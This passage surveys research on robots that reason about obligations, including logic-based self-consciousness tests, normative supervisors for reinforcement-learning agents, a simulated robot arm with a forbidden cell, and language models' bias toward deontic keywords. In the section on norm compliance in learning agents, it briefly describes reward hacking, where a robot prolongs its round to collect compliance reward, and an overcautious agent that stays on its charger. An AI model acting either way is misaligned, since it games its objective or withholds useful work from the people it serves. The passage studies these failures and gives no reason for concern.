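The best-known demonstration uses a puzzle that the philosopher Luciano Floridi proposed as a test of self-consciousness. Three robots each receive one of five pills. Two make a robot unable to speak, and the other three do nothing. A tester then asks each robot which kind it received and accepts an answer only if it comes with a proof. In *Real Robots that Pass Human Tests of Self-Consciousness*, Bringsjord, Licato and colleagues ran the test first in the simulated environment PAGI World and then on three Nao robots.

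In the test with physical robots, taps on the head stood in for pills, and the experimenters had muted two of the three robots. When the tester asked "Which pill did you receive?", a language program turned the question into a DCEC formula and sent it to a prover. All three robots failed to find a proof and tried to say "I don't know", but only the unmuted one made a sound. It heard itself, added this fact to its knowledge and ran the prover again. It then apologised and said it could now prove it had not received a silencing pill.

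Let *pill* stand for "I received a silencing pill" and *speaks* for "I speak after the question". The robot's reasoning is short:

1. K(*pill* → ¬*speaks*) (the robots know the rules of the test)
2. K(*speaks*) (added after the robot hears itself)
3. K(¬*pill*) (from 1 and 2)

The first attempt fails because line 2 is missing. The logic is simple, but getting line 2 is difficult because the robot has to recognise the voice as its own. In the simulated version, the program inserted line 2 itself once "I don't know" had appeared on the screen, and the tester had to type the question again. Bringsjord and colleagues treat recognising one's own voice as a perception task and did not model it.

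The physical version could not have revealed whether a muted robot mistook the third robot's voice for its own. Such a robot would wrongly conclude that it had received a harmless pill, but it could not announce the conclusion. A stricter test would let every robot signal its answer another way, such as by raising an arm. The paper also doesn't report the number of runs, so it gives no estimate of how often the Naos correctly recognize their own voices.

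The test concerns what a robot knows about itself, not obligation, and none of its premises contains the operator O. Bringsjord and colleagues consider it relevant to ethics because they think a morally competent agent has to know what *it* ought to do. Bringsjord holds that no machine can be self-conscious. Despite the paper's title, he and his colleagues claim only that a robot can pass a well-defined test with the same logical structure.

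An earlier simulated robot, Cogito, passed a version of the mirror test, in which an animal shows that it recognises its reflection by touching a mark on its own head. One of Cogito's axioms is that if another agent twice makes the same movement as Cogito at the same moment, that agent is its reflection. From this, Cogito infers that the red mark it can see is on its own forehead. It does not want the mark and knows that wiping removes it, so it intends to wipe it off. The axiom works in a room with a mirror but can fail elsewhere. If a care home resident with a plaster on her forehead copied the robot's waves as it made them, the robot would wrongly conclude that she was its reflection and wipe its own head.

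### Other robots that check what they may do

In the late 2010s, an editorial by Winfield, Michael and colleagues in *Machine Ethics* counted only five experimental demonstrations of ethical robots, including their own group's and the akratic robot. Two of the others are close to deontic logic. Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz built a robot that refuses an instruction if it reasons that obeying would harm the robot itself, and the editorial describes its reasoning as based on obligation and permissibility. Jaeeun Shim, Ronald Arkin and Michael Pettinatti used an ethical governor in a robot that watches a patient talk to a healthcare adviser. In four scripted scenarios, the robot intervened with speech and gestures, for instance to point out that the patient had once reacted badly to a medicine. It sensed only how loudly the patient spoke, whether the patient stood up to leave, and when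 the adviser recommended a medicine.

HERA, a software library that Felix Lindner, Martin Mose Bentzen and Bernhard Nebel presented in 2017, uses model checking. The designer describes the possible actions and their causal effects, and the program checks whether an action satisfies a formula for an ethical principle, such as the doctrine of double effect. HERA evaluates the formula in one given model, so it avoids DCEC's open-ended search for a proof, but the designer has to supply the whole model.

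Some designers think military robots need only simple logic. In a Robohub interview, a roboticist who works on governing lethal robots credited Bringsjord with applying deontic logic to the problem. He said his own group had relied mostly on first-order logic, which "doesn't have to be deep" because the rules are so explicit.

### Work since 2020

Titles from 2020 to 2022 on the laboratory's publication list, RAIR Lab (2022), concern ethical reasoning under uncertainty, conflicting arguments in self-driving cars, and turning proofs in modal logic into English explanations. Such explanations would help overseers read a robot's proofs, which was an original aim. None of these titles mentions a new test of obligations on a physical robot, though a title could easily leave that out. The 2021 paper by Bringsjord and colleagues about conflicting reports is meant for settings where many of the agents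 "may be robots", but its example, a military squad outside a former hospital, is imaginary.

Other groups have also relied on simulation, including Shea-Blymyer and Abbas for their drone and Waldner and colleagues for their 2026 robot arm.

### Are these proofs of concept?

Winfield and colleagues write that the five demonstrations they count all took place in constrained laboratory settings, with robots whose ethics was very limited. They regard these as proofs of concept, "far from practical application", but say they give confidence that minimally ethical robots are possible in principle. Bringsjord and colleagues similarly defend their demonstration with silenced robots, saying that the goal of morally competent robots is "Brobdingnagian" (gigantic) and that the only way forward is one step at a time.

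This is a fair reply to some criticisms. We learn little about the logical part of a demonstration by repeating it, because a prover with the same premises and enough time will find the same proof every time. The three lines that settle the silencing puzzle are valid however many times the robots perform it. Outsiders can check the formulas instead, which the laboratory has made easier by publishing its provers and simulator.

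The reply is weaker for the step of turning what a robot perceives into formulas. A prover cannot correct a robot that mishears a voice, and only repeated trials would show how often that happens. In the silenced-robot study, people wrote the robots' starting knowledge by hand, and generating such formulas automatically from English was left for future work. Winfield and colleagues consider perception a major unsolved problem for all ethical robots, because a robot has to recognise that a person is at risk before it can apply any rule about risk. It would also have to notice whether a resident is frail, which increases the danger, and whether a nurse is present, which changes what the robot should do.

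Tests with people would show whether the formalised duties are the right ones. Anderson and Anderson asked five ethicists to judge decisions made by GenEth, their system that learns ethical principles from cases. The ethicists' agreement with the system ranged from 75% to 100% across areas. Neither of the two 2015 Rensselaer studies reports a panel or a user trial. Scheutz and Thomas Arnold object that such a panel judges only the decisions and ignores the reasoning behind them, and they prefer verification. A proof-based robot could satisfy both sides more easily than most, since a panel could read its premises and proofs along with its decisions.

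Independent replication also seems rare. No group in the editorial's list of five repeated another group's demonstration. None of the four Rensselaer demonstrations tests what a robot does after it has failed in a duty. For a care home, the most useful experiment would probably be a new one that tests a contrary-to-duty obligation, one that applies after such a failure, by making the robot's delivery fail for a different reason each morning. The experimenters could block the lift, hide the tablets or give the robot a schedule it cannot keep, then count how often it stays silent when it should and how often it tells a nurse.

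## Do these logics help when a robot's perception and planning are learned?

A working robot has to get most of its facts from its sensors and from what people tell it, not from premises researchers wrote by hand. *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind* (Briggs, 2012) showed how much even a single rule requires of a robot.

His imagined robot moves among coloured towers of soda cans, and its only rule is not to knock down a tower that doesn't belong to its operator. A perfect reasoner for this rule is trivial to write. If the operator orders the robot to knock down a red tower that belongs to somebody else, it refuses. But if the operator steers it in front of the tower and says "go straight", it drives into the cans, because nobody told it that driving forward knocks down any tower in its way. The programmer can add that fact, but will then need others for a tower hidden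 behind another one, or a tower that topples onto its neighbour. A robot that worked through every such consequence might never act.

The operator can also lie. The first design accepts every statement as true, so he only has to say that its sensor is faulty and the red tower is green. The second relies on its own sensors, so he says that the owner has given him the red tower, a claim no sensor can check. The third rejects everything he says once he has ordered something forbidden. This stops the lies from working, but it also blocks an honest user who mixed up two towers and now can't explain the mistake.

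Briggs concluded that the robot has to find out whether the operator knows the rule, realises that his command will break it, and still wants the command carried out. In a care home, a porter who says that the doctor has stopped a resident's tablets may be lying, mistaken or right. DCEC's speech rule would not help the robot tell which, because under it a hearer always concludes that the speaker believes what he says.

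### A robot arm with a forbidden cell

Waldner and colleagues measured how much harm false facts cause. In their 2026 simulation, a Franka arm (a common research robot) pushes a nine-centimetre cube across a three-by-three grid. The cube has to move from an outer cell to the opposite one, but the direct route crosses the centre cell, which is forbidden.

The planner doesn't receive the cube's position. It gets a camera image and the arm's own joint readings. A learned world model, a network that predicts the result of an action, forecasts what each push would do, and small networks called probes read the cube's position out of the forecast. The planner grows a tree of plans up to three pushes long, carries out the first push of the best one and plans again. The rule engine works from facts such as "the cube is in cell 4", which come from the probes. Four of its rules matter most:

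- **R2:** the cube must not be in the centre cell.
- **R4:** if a sign beside the grid is green, the cube may be in the centre. R4 outranks R2.
- **R9:** if the cube is permitted to be in the centre and also permitted to be out of it, the arm must not move.
- **R10:** the cube must not be in the centre, and if it is there, it must leave.

A yellow sign obliges the cube to visit a yellow cell first. When the cube gets there, the sign turns green if the cube has stayed out of the centre and red if it has crossed it.

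R10 expresses a contrary-to-duty obligation in a single rule. The engine first derives the duty to stay out of the centre. Once its facts include the cube being in the centre, it derives the duty to leave, and the planner takes the nearest legal cell as its new goal.

R9 handles conflicts between rules. Another rule obliges the cube to be in the centre when the sign is red, which contradicts R2, and neither rule outranks the other. In standard deontic logic, this conflict would make everything obligatory. Here, each obligation implies a permission, so being in the centre and being out of it are both permitted, and R9 freezes the arm.

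Copying R9 is risky because, if "permitted" means only "not forbidden", the robot will stop whenever an act is optional. Under a green sign, for example, the cube may enter the centre but doesn't have to, so R9 would freeze the arm under that definition. The arm did move under a green sign, so the program presumably counts only permissions that come from a rule.

### What perception errors cost

Waldner and colleagues ran 400 episodes with each of three kinds of agent. The "realistic" agent ignores the rules and takes the plan that ends closest to the goal. The "deviant" agent adds half a cell to the remaining distance for each predicted violation, so it breaks a rule when doing so shortens the distance by more than the penalty. The "social" agent discards every push that it predicts will put the cube somewhere illegal.

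An episode counted as lawful only if no part of the cube entered a forbidden cell. The social agent's episodes were lawful 64.7% of the time, 5.9 times as often as the realistic agent's. The social agent reached the goal in 66.2% of episodes, against 99.8% for the realistic agent and 95.8% for the deviant one. Waldner and colleagues explain that a cube that has broken the rule gets a red sign, and the freeze then keeps it from the goal.

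A fourth agent had the same rules and planner as the social one but used the simulator's true positions, and it kept the law in 93% of episodes. The 28.3-point difference between the two therefore comes from errors in perception and forecasting. A cube in the middle of its cell has about two centimetres to spare on each side, and the median error in its position was 1.9 centimetres, so ordinary errors can put an edge over the line. One error in ten was at least half a cell, and one in a hundred was more than a whole cell.

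The social agent did much better when it checked each push as though the cube were larger. With a margin of four centimetres, it kept the law in 88.7% of episodes and reached the goal more often. Waldner and colleagues leave the choice of margin to future work. No modest margin protects against an error of a whole cell. In a care home, a generous margin around the robot would hardly hinder it in a wide corridor but could stop it from passing through a doorway.

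False facts also triggered unnecessary repairs. The engine derived R10's duty to leave the centre 129 times for the social agent, and in 68 of those cases the cube was not in the centre. The agent then gave up its goal to correct a violation that had not happened, which the compliance scores do not record. The same kind of error could be dangerous in the care home. If the repair for a missed dose is to bring it late, a robot that wrongly detects a missed dose will bring a second one. A real violation that the probes miss triggers no repair.

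The program logs the rule, the facts and the verdict behind each decision. By comparing the log with the true positions from the simulator, Waldner and colleagues could tell whether perception or reasoning caused an error. This is an advantage over a network that only outputs an action, but a care home has no simulator, so staff would have to check the log against what they saw.

### One rule, four readings

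"The cube must not be in the centre cell" is ambiguous. It could apply to the cube's midpoint or to any part of it, and to the whole path or only to the places where the cube comes to rest. Waldner and colleagues rescored the same episodes under all four readings, counting only R2. The table gives the share of episodes that complied under each.

| What must stay out of the centre | Social | Deviant | Realistic |
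|---|---|---|---|
| The midpoint, at rest | 97.8% | 68.0% | 35.2% |
| The midpoint, along the whole path | 94.8% | 55.7% | 13.8% |
| Any part, at rest | 83.3% | 49.7% | 13.0% |
| Any part, along the whole path | 65.5% | 44.8% | 11.3% |

The arm behaves the same way in every row, yet the social agent's score varies by 32.3 points. The logic cannot settle which reading of "in cell 4" is right, because the rule engine treats the phrase as a single symbol. In the care home, the rule "the robot must not enter room 4" doesn't specify whether the robot may reach through the door to put a tray on the table. Waldner and colleagues recommend that whoever drafts a rule also supply the test for it, so that an engineer doesn't make the choice unnoticed.

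All of these figures come from one simulated table with one forbidden cell. The cube could not rotate, and the sign changed colour according to the cube's true position, not the probes' estimate of it. Waldner and colleagues have not run the system on a physical arm, where they expect a further gap.

### Supervising a learned policy

The planner in that study searches for a new plan before every push. Many robots instead use a policy learned in advance by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with numerical rewards. In 2021, Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues placed a prover for defeasible deontic logic between such a policy and its actions (*A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*). At each step, the supervisor turns the current state into facts, derives which actions the norms forbid, and lets the policy choose among the rest.

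They tested it on the arcade game Pac-Man, whose player eats pellets in a maze while ghosts give chase. After eating a special pellet, the player can eat ghosts for extra points. The "vegan" version forbids eating ghosts. The policy chooses among only five actions (the four directions and stopping), so the designers added rules for when an action counts as eating a ghost. For example, moving north counts if a vulnerable ghost could be in the cell to the north. Briggs's robot had no such rule linking "go straight" to "knock down the tower". These rules are easy to write for a game with five actions, but far harder for a robot among people and furniture.

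If every action breaks a norm, the supervisor scores each action by the number of norms it complies with minus the number it violates, and picks the action with the highest score. Since the score only counts norms, running into a resident would weigh the same as arriving late.

Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, also used the prover during training. Whenever it could prove that a move was forbidden, the learner received a penalty, kept separate from the game score. After 9,000 training games on a small grid with one ghost, 1,000 test games gave these results:

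| How the agent learned and played | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the score alone | 68.5% | 442 | 0.851 |
| The same, with the supervisor blocking moves | 46.6% | 25 | 0 |
| Trained with penalties | 82.0% | 434 | 0.142 |
| Trained with penalties, with the supervisor blocking moves | 86.3% | 448 | 0.001 |

The supervisor alone stopped the agent from eating ghosts but ruined its play, because its policy relied on moves it could no longer make. A care robot that had learned to take short cuts through residents' rooms would likewise have to turn back at every door if a supervisor barred it from entering. Penalties alone made the agent take the ban into account when planning, but it still ate a ghost about once in seven games. With both the supervisor and the penalties, it ate one ghost in 1,000 games, when it ran into the ghost just as it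 ate the special pellet.

When Neufeld added an explicit permission to eat the ghost, the penalties disappeared, and the trained agent played exactly like the one that had learned from the score alone. So the change in behaviour had come from the rules, not from a side effect of the training. But a policy trained with penalties must be retrained when a rule changes, whereas the supervisor can apply a new rule at the next move.

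Contrary-to-duty obligations caused trouble here too. Suppose the robot can do one of three things at eight o'clock: bring the medicine, tell a nurse that it can't, or carry on with its round. It ought to bring the medicine, and if it doesn't, it ought to tell the nurse. Because the robot can do only one of these at a time, the prover derives from the first duty that the other two are forbidden. This conclusion is strict, so it defeats the second rule. The learner then receives the same penalty for telling the nurse as for carrying on with its round, so the penalty doesn't steer it toward telling her. Neufeld suggested grading the penalties by how much of the rule book an action violates.

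Neufeld (2024), working with two colleagues, adapted the "restraining bolt" in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents*. The method is named after a device that controls droids in *Star Wars*. The designer writes down the condition under which each norm is violated and attaches a penalty to it. For example, if missing a dose and failing to tell the nurse each carry a penalty, a robot that misses the dose still does better by telling her. This recalls Anderson's proposal from the 1950s to define obligation through violation, but the designer writes the conditions in temporal logic, without the obligation operator O.

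The method penalises violations rather than rewarding compliance because such rewards can backfire. A robot complies with "if you miss a dose, tell a nurse" in every minute that it hasn't missed a dose, so if it is rewarded for complying, it may learn to prolong its round to collect more reward. *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, 2026) extends the method to neural networks and describes another problem. If norms have a strict order of priority and the top one always carries some risk of violation, the agent may ignore all the others to reduce that risk slightly. For example, a care robot whose top norm is never to bump into anyone might stay on its charger. The extended method therefore lets a large improvement on a lower norm outweigh a small loss on a higher one.

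Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler leave perception aside by assuming a function that labels each state with the facts true in it. They concede that this would be a strong assumption in many real problems, and suggest that a method such as object detection could supply the labels. The robot arm had labels of that kind, and more than half of the social agent's repair duties were false alarms.

### When the rules change

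Rules also change while a robot is at work. In a second experiment, Waldner and colleagues switched the sign to white after three steps and added a rule sending the cube back to its starting cell. The cube was in the centre at that moment in 152 of 400 episodes. In 112 of these it had been there legally, under a green sign, so the change itself put the agent in breach. By the next step the repair rule had moved the cube to a legal cell in 114 of the 152 cases, and in 329 of the 400 episodes the cube got back to its start. A care home that withdraws a robot's permission to enter a room likewise has to decide what the robot should do if it is already inside.

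The researchers changed the rules in that experiment themselves, but in *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms*, Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2026) let users change the rules of their program, SocialBot, in conversation. SocialBot is a dialogue agent, not a robot. It turns a sentence such as "You may tell my husband what prescriptions I'm taking" into a norm with a context, a behaviour and a status. Before it carries out a plan, it checks whether the person concerned would permit the act, given everything she has said.

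If she has said nothing relevant, the designer has to choose a default. SocialBot assumes that sharing information is forbidden, while for acts such as walking, Olson and colleagues think it more reasonable to assume permission. If her statements conflict, a permission prevails only if she gave it after the prohibition and it covers the same behaviour or part of it. Otherwise the prohibition wins wherever the two overlap. In a care home this would work as follows:

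- A resident says "Don't share my medical records" and later "You may tell my daughter which tablets I take". The robot may tell the daughter about the tablets and nothing else.
- She says the same two things in the opposite order. The robot may not tell the daughter anything.
- She says "Don't tell my daughter which tablets I take" and later "You may share my medical records with my daughter". The tablets stay secret, although she may have meant to lift the ban.

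Olson and colleagues proved that the method never yields both permission and prohibition for the same act in the same context. They also tested SocialBot on 1,536 synthetic dialogues about people's likes and dislikes, and it answered every query correctly. The test shows that the program implements the rules and can parse the sentences. It is weak evidence about real conversation, because the sentences were simple and the researchers had labelled the right answers themselves.

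SocialBot has two limits that matter for a care robot. It cannot weigh one person's norms against another's, so it could not handle a disagreement between a nurse and a resident. It also treats obligations as permissions. The instruction "You must share my health conditions with my children" allows it to answer the children but gives it no reason to contact them. Similarly, an order to bring the medicine would only permit the delivery.

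### Rules in ordinary language

A designer could give the robot its rules in plain English instead of formulas and let a language model apply them. A rule such as "Don't enter room 4 unless it's really necessary" is hard to formalise because somebody has to supply the fact that entering is necessary, whereas a language model can at least estimate this from the robot's camera and microphone input. This approach depends on whether the model can identify what is obligatory.

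Park, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Deontological Keyword Bias*, found that language models relied heavily on single words when judging whether a sentence was deontic. They gave several models 445 everyday sentences that express no real duty, first as written and then with "must", "ought to", "should" or "have to" added. The share judged deontic rose from 2% to 98% for GPT-4o and from 1% to 86% for the larger of two Llama models. The added words influenced people less. On a scale of obligation from 0 to 5, the average human rating rose from 1.90 to 3.33, while GPT-4o's rose from 0.10 to 4.90.

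The bias also made GPT-4o miss duties stated without these words. It recognised only 6% of such sentences as deontic. For a care robot, missing a duty may be the worse error. A robot that took a poster saying "You must see our garden in May" as an instruction could go outside, but a nurse would soon notice. If it took "Mrs B has her insulin before breakfast" in a care plan as a description, it might not bring the insulin.

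The size of the effect depends partly on what the models are asked. It is reasonable to call "You must take an umbrella" deontic, since "must" is a deontic word. When Park and colleagues asked instead whether a sentence mandates compliance in all cases, GPT-4o and two other models said yes to almost none of the everyday sentences, with or without the added keyword, but the keyword still swayed the remaining models. When the models were shown four labelled examples and asked to reason first, on average they judged 28% of the everyday sentences with an added keyword deontic, down from 88%, and still recognised 95% of the genuine duties.

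Park and colleagues also wrote 110 scenarios in which somebody cannot fulfil an obligation, and asked models whether compliance was still required. Adding "must" made little difference in these scenarios. So a model that mislabels a sentence may still reason sensibly about a situation, which is closer to what a robot needs. The tests covered models from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

None of these tests involved a robot choosing an action. *Where Norms and References Collide* (Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues, 2026) comes somewhat closer. It presents a human-validated test of whether language models can use the norms of a situation to work out which object a speaker means. If a resident asks for "the cup" and one of the two cups on the table belongs to her neighbour, a robot needs to apply a norm about ownership before it reaches for either.

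A language model could also translate the home's rules into formulas once, for a nurse to check, and leave the daily decisions to a prover. If the model translated advice as a duty, the error would appear as an O, the obligation operator, in a list the nurse can read and correct. A model that reread the English rules before every action might make the same mistake on some days and not others, depending on how someone phrased a request.
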